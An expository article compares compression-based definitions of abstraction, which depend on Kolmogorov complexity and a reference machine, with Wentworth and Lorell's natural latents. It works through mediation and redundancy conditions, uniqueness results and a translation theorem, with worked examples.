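# Defining abstractions by redundancy and conditional independence instead of compression

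## Why does a compression-based abstraction depend on a reference machine?

An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters about something and drops the detail, as the temperature of a gas summarises the motions of its molecules. It is hard to define what matters without relying on the tastes of whoever is summarising. One family of definitions comes from data compression. These take the shortest possible description of the data, separate the part that states regularities from the part that records noise, and call the first part the abstraction. A rival definition, best known from the "natural latents" of John Wentworth and David Lorell, starts from several variables and looks for another variable that explains all the dependence between them and can be determined from each of them alone. Compression is the older idea, and its chief weakness is that "shortest" is undefined until someone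 chooses a language for the description.

### Shortest descriptions and their two parts

Here, a description is a computer program that prints the data and halts. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. The programs run on a fixed *reference machine*, a universal computer that can imitate any other computer when given suitable instructions. Fixing the reference machine is equivalent to fixing a general-purpose programming language.

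Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second came from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. This is because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so in any language, fewer than one string in a thousand of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no discernible order, and it compresses to a fixed fraction of its length, roughly 72 per cent. No algorithm computes K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for every x, but an ordinary compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound.

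A shortest program has to reproduce the noise in the data along with everything else, so it is not yet an abstraction. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of observations of heavenly bodies. A good description of these data first states the laws of gravity and the instrument settings, then lists the measurement errors. An abstraction should keep only the laws and settings.

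To make this split exact, take as a model of x any finite set S of strings that contains x. A two-part description consists of a program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits, followed by the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Such a description can never beat the shortest program by more than a constant, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + constant.

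The set of all strings of the same length as x has a very short program but captures only x's length, while the set containing only x captures everything about x, including noise. For some sets between these extremes, the two sides of the inequality agree up to the constant, so the split adds at most a constant number of bits. The shortest program for such a set is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic* of x. The set containing only x also meets this condition, so the definition further requires the set with the smallest K(S) among those that meet it. The shortest program for that set is the *algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic*, which is the compression theorist's abstraction of x.

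Suppose a coin is flipped 1,000 times and lands heads 250 times. Let S be the set of all sequences of 1,000 flips with exactly 250 heads. Once the length is known, stating the number 250 takes about 10 bits, and identifying the actual sequence within S takes about 806 more. If the flips have no further pattern, the abstraction is "250 heads in 1,000" and the order of the flips is noise. If all the heads came first, S would be a poor model, because a much shorter program could print the sequence. Lossy compression can use the same split between abstraction and noise. To send a picture of rain over a narrow channel, a sender can transmit "rain" and let the receiver draw the drops at random.

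Péter Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi worked out this theory in *Algorithmic Statistics*. They also found that for some rare strings, the simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the string itself, so these strings have no useful abstraction. In practice, statisticians use a related method, the minimum description length principle, which replaces universal programs with a more limited code. It picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data D with its help. In a recent compression-based definition, *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025) uses algorithmic information theory to define a compositional representation as an expressive one that can be described as a simple function of its parts.

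### Where the constant comes from

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine. The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*: for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant depends on U and V but not on x, however long x may be.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on machine V. Because U is universal, it can run an interpreter, a program that reads V's programs and carries them out. The interpreter followed by p is then a program for x on U. U's shortest program for x can be no longer than this, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a numbered list of all Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His universal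 machine reads a number i and then behaves like machine i. The only overhead is the 2|i| + 1 bits needed to state i in a form that marks its own end, where |i| is the length of i as a binary string. The theorem requires a universal machine that can run other machines' programs without padding them, so it does not cover one that demands a wasteful encoding of its input. Bédard considers the constant irrelevant because it does not matter for long enough strings.

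Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, presented very compact interpreters for two minimal programming languages. The one for binary lambda calculus, written in that language itself, takes 232 bits. The same interpreter written in C takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, according to the author's notes on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable machines would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and his doubt that anybody could single out one machine without explicit arbitrariness. Chaitin, in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, used a special version of LISP he had invented for the purpose, and remarked that any universal machine of the right kind would do.

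### When a few hundred bits decide the matter

A few hundred bits are negligible relative to a long file but significant relative to a short one, and even more so relative to the model part of a description. Consider a 400-bit string in which every odd position holds a 0 and the 200 even positions record flips of a fair coin, with 1 for each of the 100 heads. The count model is the set of all 400-bit strings with exactly 100 ones, and the position model is the set of all 400-bit strings with 0 in every odd position. Locating the string takes about 320 bits within the first set and exactly 200 within the second. Suppose machine U needs 20 bits to state the count model and 40 to state the position model. Suppose machine V also needs 20 bits for the count model but has no short way to express the rule about odd positions, so its shortest description of the position model has to load a 232-bit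 interpreter for U.

| Machine | Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | count | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| U | position | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| V | count | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| V | position | 272 | 200 | 472 |

The best description on U includes the position rule as structure, while the best description on V keeps only the number of ones and treats the rule as noise. Both machines are universal and obey the invariance theorem, yet they rank the two candidate abstractions in opposite orders. Grünwald writes that with small samples, the hypothesis chosen by idealised minimum description length may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. He gives this as one of two reasons why the idealised form is not practically applicable.

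The dependence on the reference machine can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that behaves just like an existing one except that one very short program triggers a long program of the designer's choice. The simplest version reserves the single bit 0 for the long program and puts a 1 in front of every ordinary program. The designer's chosen string or model then has a one-bit description, and the shortest description of anything else is at most one bit longer than before. Conversely, a machine built to seldom output strings of zeros would make a string of zeros look more complex than any other string of the same length.

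A recent experiment suggests how much the choice of language can affect program length on short data. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) tests whether language models can write short programs that reproduce given sequences. Some of the sequences came from random programs in a small purpose-built language, with primitives for operations such as ranges, repetitions and reversals, and averaged about 76 bytes, or 600 bits. Correct programs from a model trained on that language averaged 0.56 times the length of the gzipped sequence, while correct Python programs from GPT-4o averaged 1.65 times that length. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure the constant, because the models differed in training, the Python programs were encoded with gzip and the others with a code designed for their language, and nobody knows the shortest program in either language. Still, one would expect shorter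 programs in a language that already contains the concepts that generated the data.

In Bayesian terms, choosing a reference machine means choosing a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), so a hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than another is favored by about a million to one. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the minimum description length method as replacing an unknown prior with a fixed one that depends on the code for the hypotheses, so "the shortest description" still depends on a prior even though the phrase doesn't mention one.

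More data can outweigh the choice of machine. In the example above, the count model needs about 0.31 more bits than the position model to encode each further bit of the same kind, so even on V the position model gives the shorter description once the string exceeds roughly 825 bits. Defenders of the invariance theorem have this situation in mind, and they are right about it. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic", meaning that its meaningful statements concern strings of increasing length, and that simply claiming a particular string has complexity b is not very meaningful. But the theorem does not guarantee that the machine's effect will fade quickly or smoothly. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and that the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

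More data does not always remove the dependence on the reference machine. If two models fit all the data equally well, they differ only in the number of bits needed to state them, so the choice between them always depends on the machine. The dependence also remains for a single finite object, because its length is fixed. For any given string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit, so the invariance theorem alone does not rule out any value for that complexity. This is awkward because the theory was developed for single objects. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) quotes a passage in which Kolmogorov thought that probabilities worked well enough for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not for the information in a novel.

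The constant is also large compared with the abstraction itself. In the example of 1,000 flips, stating the number of heads took 10 bits, against 232 for the interpreter. The number of bits needed to state the heads count grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips, and would reach 232 after something like 10^70 flips. So although the machine soon stops mattering to the total length, the size of such an abstraction depends on the machine as much as on the coin for any realistic amount of data. Its content may stop depending on the machine with much less data.

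Admitting only simple reference machines, with no particular strings built in, rules out the worst cases but doesn't remove the dependence. It may still be enough for many purposes. A machine's simplicity is measured by the length of its shortest interpreter, and that length depends on the language chosen to write the interpreter. For example, an interpreter for Tromp's machine takes 232 bits in its own language and 5,200 bits in C.

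### Measuring information without programs

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory measures information without using programs. It starts from a *probability distribution*, which assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers add up to 1. For a fair coin, it assigns ½ to heads and ½ to tails.

The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to report its outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X is a fair coin flip, H(X|Y) is 0 when Y is an accurate record of that flip and 1 bit when Y is the flip of an unrelated coin. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how many bits of uncertainty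 about one variable are removed, on average, by knowing the other. It is 1 bit for the flip and its record and 0 for the unrelated coins, and I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X).

X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if, for someone who already knows Z, learning Y changes nothing about what they should expect of X. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The flips are dependent because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50 to 82 per cent, and each flip gives about 0.32 bits of information about the other. If the person knows which coin they drew, the first flip gives them no further information about the second.

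The last basic quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The divergence of P from Q is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. Encoding the coin that lands heads a quarter of the time with the fair-coin code, at 1 bit per flip, takes 0.19 extra bits per flip. Encoding the fair coin with the biased coin's code takes 0.21 extra bits, so the order of the two distributions matters.

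Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories agree on average. If a program can compute the distribution P, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome exceeds the entropy of P by at most K(P) plus a constant, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. The theories can differ enormously about individual outcomes. A source that sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a long string that no short program can print.

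Shannon's quantities can be calculated from a probability distribution without choosing a programming language, so a definition of abstraction based on them doesn't need a reference machine. It does need a set of variables with a joint distribution, and someone has to decide how to divide the system into variables and how coarsely to record each one. The question is whether natural latents and similar definitions remove the arbitrariness of the reference machine or move it into the choice of variables and coarse-graining.

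## What do the mediation and redundancy conditions require?

Natural latents grew out of a problem about translating concepts. Two people, or a person and an AI system, can make identical predictions about what they will observe but explain them with quite different internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one of them can be sure that her concept is a function of the other's, whatever that other concept is. Their definition is an alternative to the compression-based one only because it also picks out one summary of the data as the abstraction. They do not discuss program length or present the definition as a replacement for Kolmogorov complexity.

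The *observables* X1, X2, ... are the variables that both agents try to predict, and both assign them the same joint distribution. Each agent also uses a *latent* Λ, an unobserved variable that helps explain the observables, as a coin's bias helps explain a run of flips. The agents may use different latents, but they must agree on at least one way of dividing the data into observables. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial. They usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it.

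### The two conditions

*Mediation* means that the observables are independent of one another given the latent. As a formula, the joint distribution factorises:

P(x1, ..., xn, λ) = P(λ) · P(x1|λ) · ... · P(xn|λ).

In the earlier example of a bag with two biased coins, the identity of the drawn coin mediates between the two flips.

Real data rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, so the definition allows a tolerance of ε bits. Mediation holds to within ε if the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is at most ε, where P is the true distribution and Q is the product on the right-hand side. With two observables, this divergence equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information each gives about the other once Λ is known.

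*Redundancy* means that each observable alone determines the latent. There must be functions f1, ..., fn such that Λ = f1(X1) = ... = fn(Xn). Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bike, divided into small patches of pixels. The colour of the bike is redundant over the patches to the extent that any one patch reveals it. In the approximate form,

H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i,

so no single observable may leave more than ε bits of average uncertainty about the latent. (A weaker version requires only that all the observables but any one determine it.)

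The two tolerances are comparable because both are Kullback-Leibler divergences. Wentworth and Lorell write redundancy as the statement that Xi mediates between Λ and an exact copy of Λ. Given Xi, Λ can be independent of its copy only if Xi leaves no uncertainty about Λ, and the divergence for this condition is H(Λ|Xi).

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent* over those observables.

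### Why neither condition is enough

Each condition alone has trivial solutions. X1 mediates between X1 and X2, because someone who knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it from X2. A complete record of both observables also mediates. A constant, such as the number 7, satisfies redundancy because its value is always known. Mediation therefore sets a minimum on the information a latent contains, and redundancy sets a maximum. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a comment on the paper, describes a mediator as containing essentially all the information that the observables share, and a redundant latent as containing essentially only shared information.

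Wentworth and Lorell calculate a less trivial case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The latent is the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines the median exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. So the median is redundant to within 0.058 bits.

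The median is a poor mediator, though. The two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.94 bits, which leaves a mediation error of nearly 3 bits. The coin's bias, by contrast, mediates exactly, but a batch of 1,000 flips determines it only to within about 0.03, so it can be approximately redundant only after rounding.

### Three bits, worked in full

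Let S, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, and let the observables be X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2). S stands for "shared" and N for "noise". Each observable has an entropy of 2 bits and the pair has an entropy of 3 bits, so the mutual information between X1 and X2 is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit.

There are eight possible outcomes, each with probability 1/8. The mediation test for a candidate latent λ compares P(λ) · P(x1|λ) · P(x2|λ) with 1/8 for each outcome.

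When Λ = S, each value of Λ has probability 1/2. Given S, each observable has two equally likely values, so the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. This matches the true probability, so the divergence is 0. Both observables include S, so H(S|X1) and H(S|X2) are also 0, and S is an exact natural latent.

Now take Λ = N1. Given N1, X1 has two equally likely values but X2 still has four, so the product is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is twice as large for every outcome, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. N1 also fails the redundancy condition because, although X1 includes it, X2 gives no information about it, so H(N1|X2) = 1 bit.

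If Λ = (S, N1), the latent is all of X1. The product is 1/4 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/8, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy fails because X2 determines S but gives no information about N1.

| Latent | Product for each outcome | Mediation error | H(Λ∣X1) | H(Λ∣X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 | 1/16 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (S, N1) | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| a constant | 1/16 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

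Tolerances allow latents that only approximately satisfy the conditions. Suppose the latent is a copy of S that an independent random error flips 1 per cent of the time. Either observable then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the copy, and the copy leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S, so all three errors are 0.08 bits. The copy is an approximate natural latent at a tolerance of 0.1 bits but not at 0.05.

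The result depends on how the bits are grouped into X1 and X2. Without that grouping, the three fair bits S, N1 and N2 would be interchangeable. S differs from the other two only because it belongs to both observables.

### When an exact natural latent exists

Many sets of observables have no exact natural latent. Suppose Λ is natural over X1 and X2. By redundancy, Λ equals both f1(X1) and f2(X2), so

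f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

Wentworth and Lorell call this a *deterministic constraint* between the observables. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be independent given its value. Conversely, if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, that value is a natural latent. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if there is a deterministic constraint whose value makes the observables conditionally independent.

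One can check this by hand when there are few possible values. The function f1 gives each value of X1 a label, and f2 does the same for X2. If some value of X2 can occur with two different values of X1, those two values must get the same label, because the label of X2 has to match both. In the three-bit example, X2 = (0, 0) can occur with X1 = (0, 0) or X1 = (0, 1), so those two values of X1 share a label. No value of X2 can occur with both a value of X1 that begins with 0 and one that begins with 1. The most detailed labelling possible therefore has two labels, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1. Within each label, the four combinations of N1 and N2 are equally likely, so the observables are independent, as required.

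The two flips of a coin from the bag fail this test. Either result on the first flip can occur with either result on the second, so all outcomes must get the same label. The only deterministic constraint is therefore a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the flips as dependent as before. They have no exact natural latent. The coin's identity mediates perfectly between the flips, but it fails the redundancy condition because a single flip leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is.

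This argument applies whenever every combination of the observables' values has a nonzero probability. The observables then have an exact natural latent only if they are independent. For example, if X1 and X2 each recorded S with an independent error only once in a million times, they would have no exact natural latent, although S would still meet both conditions to within a tiny tolerance. The approximate conditions therefore matter more in practice, and Wentworth and Lorell say that interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

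### A gas and a pair of drawings

Their standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, with an unknown temperature. The observables are the positions and velocities of the molecules in separate chunks of the gas. Each chunk is small compared with the container but holds enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates from different chunks almost always agree, so the temperature approximately satisfies the redundancy condition. It also approximately satisfies the mediation condition. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, and finer details are lost in the noise before they travel far, so once the temperature is known, the state of one chunk gives almost no information about another. The chunks must not be too close together, because molecules near a shared boundary affect each other directly. Wentworth and Lorell present the example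 as an intuitive argument and do not calculate its tolerances.

The independence is a property of the probability distribution an observer uses to describe the gas. Suppose the gas began warmer on one side and then evened out. If its physics is deterministic, the exact positions and velocities still contain traces of the initial difference. An observer who knew the history and had unlimited computing power could find dependence between the chunks that the temperature does not explain. Temperature is a natural latent for observers who cannot follow these traces, including all real observers.

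The pair also use an invented art project that satisfies the conditions exactly. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two finished drawings are the observables, and the green lines are the natural latent. Anyone can read the green lines off either drawing, and once they are known, Alice's purple lines don't help predict Bob's. The structure matches the three-bit example, with the green lines as S and Alice's and Bob's purple lines as N1 and N2. Mediation would still hold if Bob based his purple lines on the green ones, as long as he never saw Alice's purple lines.

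The green lines may be a meaningless scribble, useless for understanding anything but these two drawings. They are still a natural latent, because "natural" describes how a latent relates to particular observables. The two conditions do not require that those observables be worth considering together.

### From information at a distance to natural latents

Wentworth's earlier work defined abstraction by distance. Topos Institute's slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, describe an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away", and make the empirical claim that people can usually choose chunks for which this summary is small. In a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the example of his water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles but whose position and orientation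 can be described with about six numbers. He also described the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which conjectures that many kinds of agents will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that humans mostly use these abstractions, and that the abstractions mostly come from information relevant at a distance.

The main mathematical result from this period was his telephone theorem of 2021, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. *The Telephone Theorem* considers a chain of messages M0, M1, M2, ..., in which each depends on the past only through the one before. The mutual information between M0 and Mn cannot rise as n grows, because passing a message on cannot add information about the original. It also cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost no information. A step loses no information about M0 only if a deterministic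 constraint f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) carries all of it. In the long run, any information that such constraints do not carry is lost.

In physical applications, the messages are successive layers that separate one part of the world from the rest, such as shells of air around a toaster or the states of a gas at successive times. For a sealed box of gas, information about the energy, number of molecules and volume persists across the layers, while information about the molecules' detailed motions is lost.

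The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, with a small random error in each, then repeats this for every new piece. No exact constraint connects one generation to the next, but the average length changes less and less as the number of strings grows. After many generations, one can still estimate the original length from the average about as well as from a single cut.

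A reader argued in a comment on the post that the theorem amounts to little more than two facts: the probabilities that Mn implies for M0 are enough to predict M0 from Mn, and these probabilities eventually stabilize. The reader also pointed out that the proof covers only information that becomes exactly constant at some point, while real information may only approach a limit. The theorem also does not show how to find a useful conserved quantity, such as temperature, in a new system.

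The summary also depends on the path along which one measures distance. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions could give different abstractions.

In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a version based on redundancy, which gives the same summary for every path. It repeatedly replaces the value of one variable with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. Only information that is present in the other variables survives this process indefinitely. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell stated mediation and redundancy directly as conditions on a latent, so the definition no longer needed a notion of distance.

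In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent can faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's. The September version has the stricter aim of making one latent a function of the other. The web version of *Natural Latents* describes an earlier write-up as "mediocre", chiefly because it used *stochastic* natural latents, which gave weaker guarantees of translation. A stochastic natural latent may contain randomness that the observables do not determine, as long as each observable alone gives as much information about the latent as all of them together. The same post reports a later proof that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

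## Why do the two conditions single out one variable?

A definition of abstraction is of little use if many unrelated variables can satisfy it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant over them. A natural latent meets both conditions, so any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. Most of what is known about natural latents follows from this theorem, which has a short proof.

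### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Two patches in the photograph of a bike might both reveal that the bike is red. If someone knew a latent that left the colour open, seeing red in one patch would lead them to expect red in the other, so the patches would still be dependent given that latent. The patches must be independent given a mediator, so a mediator must determine the colour.

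The exact statement, for any two latents Λ and Λ′, is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The left-hand side is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ. The first term on the right is the mediation error of Λ, which is the dependence between X1 and X2 that remains given Λ. The last two terms are the redundancy errors of Λ′, which are the uncertainties about Λ′ that remain given each observable alone. If Λ mediates exactly and Λ′ is exactly redundant, the right-hand side is zero, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

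Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams that show which variables depend on which. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof that uses only Shannon's quantities and can be spelled out in four steps.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1). This is the definition of conditional mutual information. The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because additional knowledge never increases average uncertainty.
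2. The other term, I(Λ′;X1|Λ), is the information that Λ′ gives about X1. Λ′ and X2 together give at least as much, so this term is at most I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ).
3. Count the information from X2 first and then whatever Λ′ adds: I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). The first part is the mediation error.
4. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty available to remove. So I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ′|X2).

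Adding the pieces gives the inequality.

The three-bit example, with X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2), shows that none of the three terms can have a smaller coefficient. In each of the first three rows below, one condition fails by 1 bit and the latent leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other variable.

| Λ | Λ′ | H(Λ′∣Λ) | I(X1;X2∣Λ) | H(Λ′∣X1) | H(Λ′∣X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
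| X1 | N2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | N1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 | S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument needs only two observables. If there are more, it applies to any two of them or to any two disjoint groups. A latent that mediates between all the observables also mediates between any two, with no larger error, so extra observables do not weaken the bound.

Under the weaker form of redundancy, however, where the observables still determine the latent after any one is dropped, the errors for the separate observables add up. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, where any 999 rolls yield nearly the same estimate of the bias but a single roll reveals little. They call the resulting bound "quite poor" and recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

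For Carol's two batches of coin flips, the bias mediates exactly and the median of the first batch is redundant to within 0.058 bits. The theorem as stated adds the mediation error to twice the larger redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This is small compared with the median's entropy of 1 bit.

The bound is loose here. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the inequality above gives 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise for the reader. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is about 0.041 bits.

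In these results, "determined" means only that the conditional entropy is low. This does imply that some function gives the right value with high probability, which an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, left open. By a standard inequality, if X leaves h bits of uncertainty about Y, the best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most h/2. Someone who knows the bias of Carol's coin will therefore guess the median wrongly at most 6 per cent of the time on the looser bound, and in fact about 1.3 per cent of the time.

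### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

By the theorem, every mediator determines a natural latent because the latent is redundant, and the latent determines every redundant variable because it is a mediator. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. In the three-bit example, the mediators include S, X1, X2 and the complete record of all three bits, and S is a function of each. The only redundant variables are S and constants, and both are functions of S.

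"Smallest" means something different here than it did for compression. The algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic is the adequate model with the shortest program, so comparing two candidates requires measuring their program lengths on some reference machine. The smallest mediator, by contrast, is a function of every other mediator. Establishing this doesn't require assigning it a length, and the inequality contains no additive constant like the one in the invariance theorem.

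Suppose Λ and Λ* are both natural latents over the same observables. Each is a mediator and each is redundant, so each determines the other. This makes them *isomorphic*, meaning that they carry the same information, perhaps under different labels, like one temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. So if any variable satisfies the two conditions, it is the only one that does, up to relabeling.

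If both latents meet every condition to within ε, each leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. In the earlier example, the copy of S with 1 per cent errors is a mediator with an error of 0.08 bits, and S is exactly redundant. The copy therefore leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S, while S leaves at most 0.16 bits about the copy. The actual uncertainty is 0.08 bits in both directions.

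This guarantee is useful only if 3ε is small compared with the information in the latent. Suppose two observables share only an alarm that sounds 1 per cent of the time. The alarm is an exact natural latent, but its entropy is only 0.08 bits. A constant, which carries no information, therefore also satisfies both conditions at a tolerance of 0.1 bits. The theorem still holds, since the constant leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, but nobody would call the alarm and the constant the same abstraction.

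Maximality is useful when someone already has a candidate and wants to know what else could be shared. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system that changes at random over time. One component of its state almost never changes over some long interval, while everything else is thoroughly mixed. They expect the stable component to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. If so, any other quantity one could read off both states must be approximately a function of that component.

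They also suggest that the two properties would lead different minds to the same concepts. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must keep working when individual inputs fail has a reason to track what is redundant. They present both as intuitive expectations. Neither follows from the theorem, which describes how latents are related but doesn't show that a learning system will find one.

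### When can one agent rely on another's concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell apply this result to the question that motivated their definition. Their translation theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same joint distribution to two observables X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between them in that agent's own model. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is redundant over X1 and X2. Her latent already mediates, so redundancy makes it a natural latent.

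One direction follows from the previous theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and a mediator determines every redundant variable. For the other direction, X1 itself mediates between X1 and X2, so Bob may use X1 as his latent. Alice's guarantee must cover that choice, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob may also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well, and it therefore meets the definition of redundancy.

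The bag of two biased coins shows how Alice can fail. Suppose her latent is the identity of the drawn coin, which mediates perfectly between the two flips. Bob's latent is the result of the first flip. They make the same predictions about the flips, but Bob's latent leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin was drawn, so he has no equivalent of Alice's concept.

Both directions also hold approximately. If Alice's latent is redundant to within ε and Bob's mediates exactly, Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then her latent must be redundant to within δ.

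The necessity half depends on how free Bob is to choose his latent. The theorem's assumptions allow him to use one half of the data as his latent, though that would be an odd way to think. If Alice knew more about Bob, for instance that his latents resembled hers, she might be able to rely on a latent that is not redundant. The sufficiency half holds for any latent Bob chooses that mediates, however strange.

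The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, as (S, N1) contains more than S, and Alice cannot recover the extra part. Translation works in both directions only if both latents are natural.

The theorem also doesn't show that the translation is easy to carry out. Suppose Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of X1. It mediates as well as X1 does, because encryption with a fixed key loses no information, and Alice's latent is still a function of it. Without the key, though, Alice may have no practical way to compute that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related gap. They write that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but speakers still have to work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world.

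Another proposed application is to scientific concepts. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory introduces new latents that explain all the interaction between them. Any concept from the old theory that was a natural latent over those two parts will be a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist could in principle check whether a concept is a natural latent before the new theory exists, because the check involves only the concept and the two parts.

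### Latents that contain their own randomness

All these results use *deterministic* natural latents. The looser, *stochastic* kind from Wentworth and Lorell's earlier write-up replaces the redundancy condition with the requirement that neither observable adds information about the latent once the other is known:

I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ ε.

The mediation condition stays the same. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, but not the other way round.

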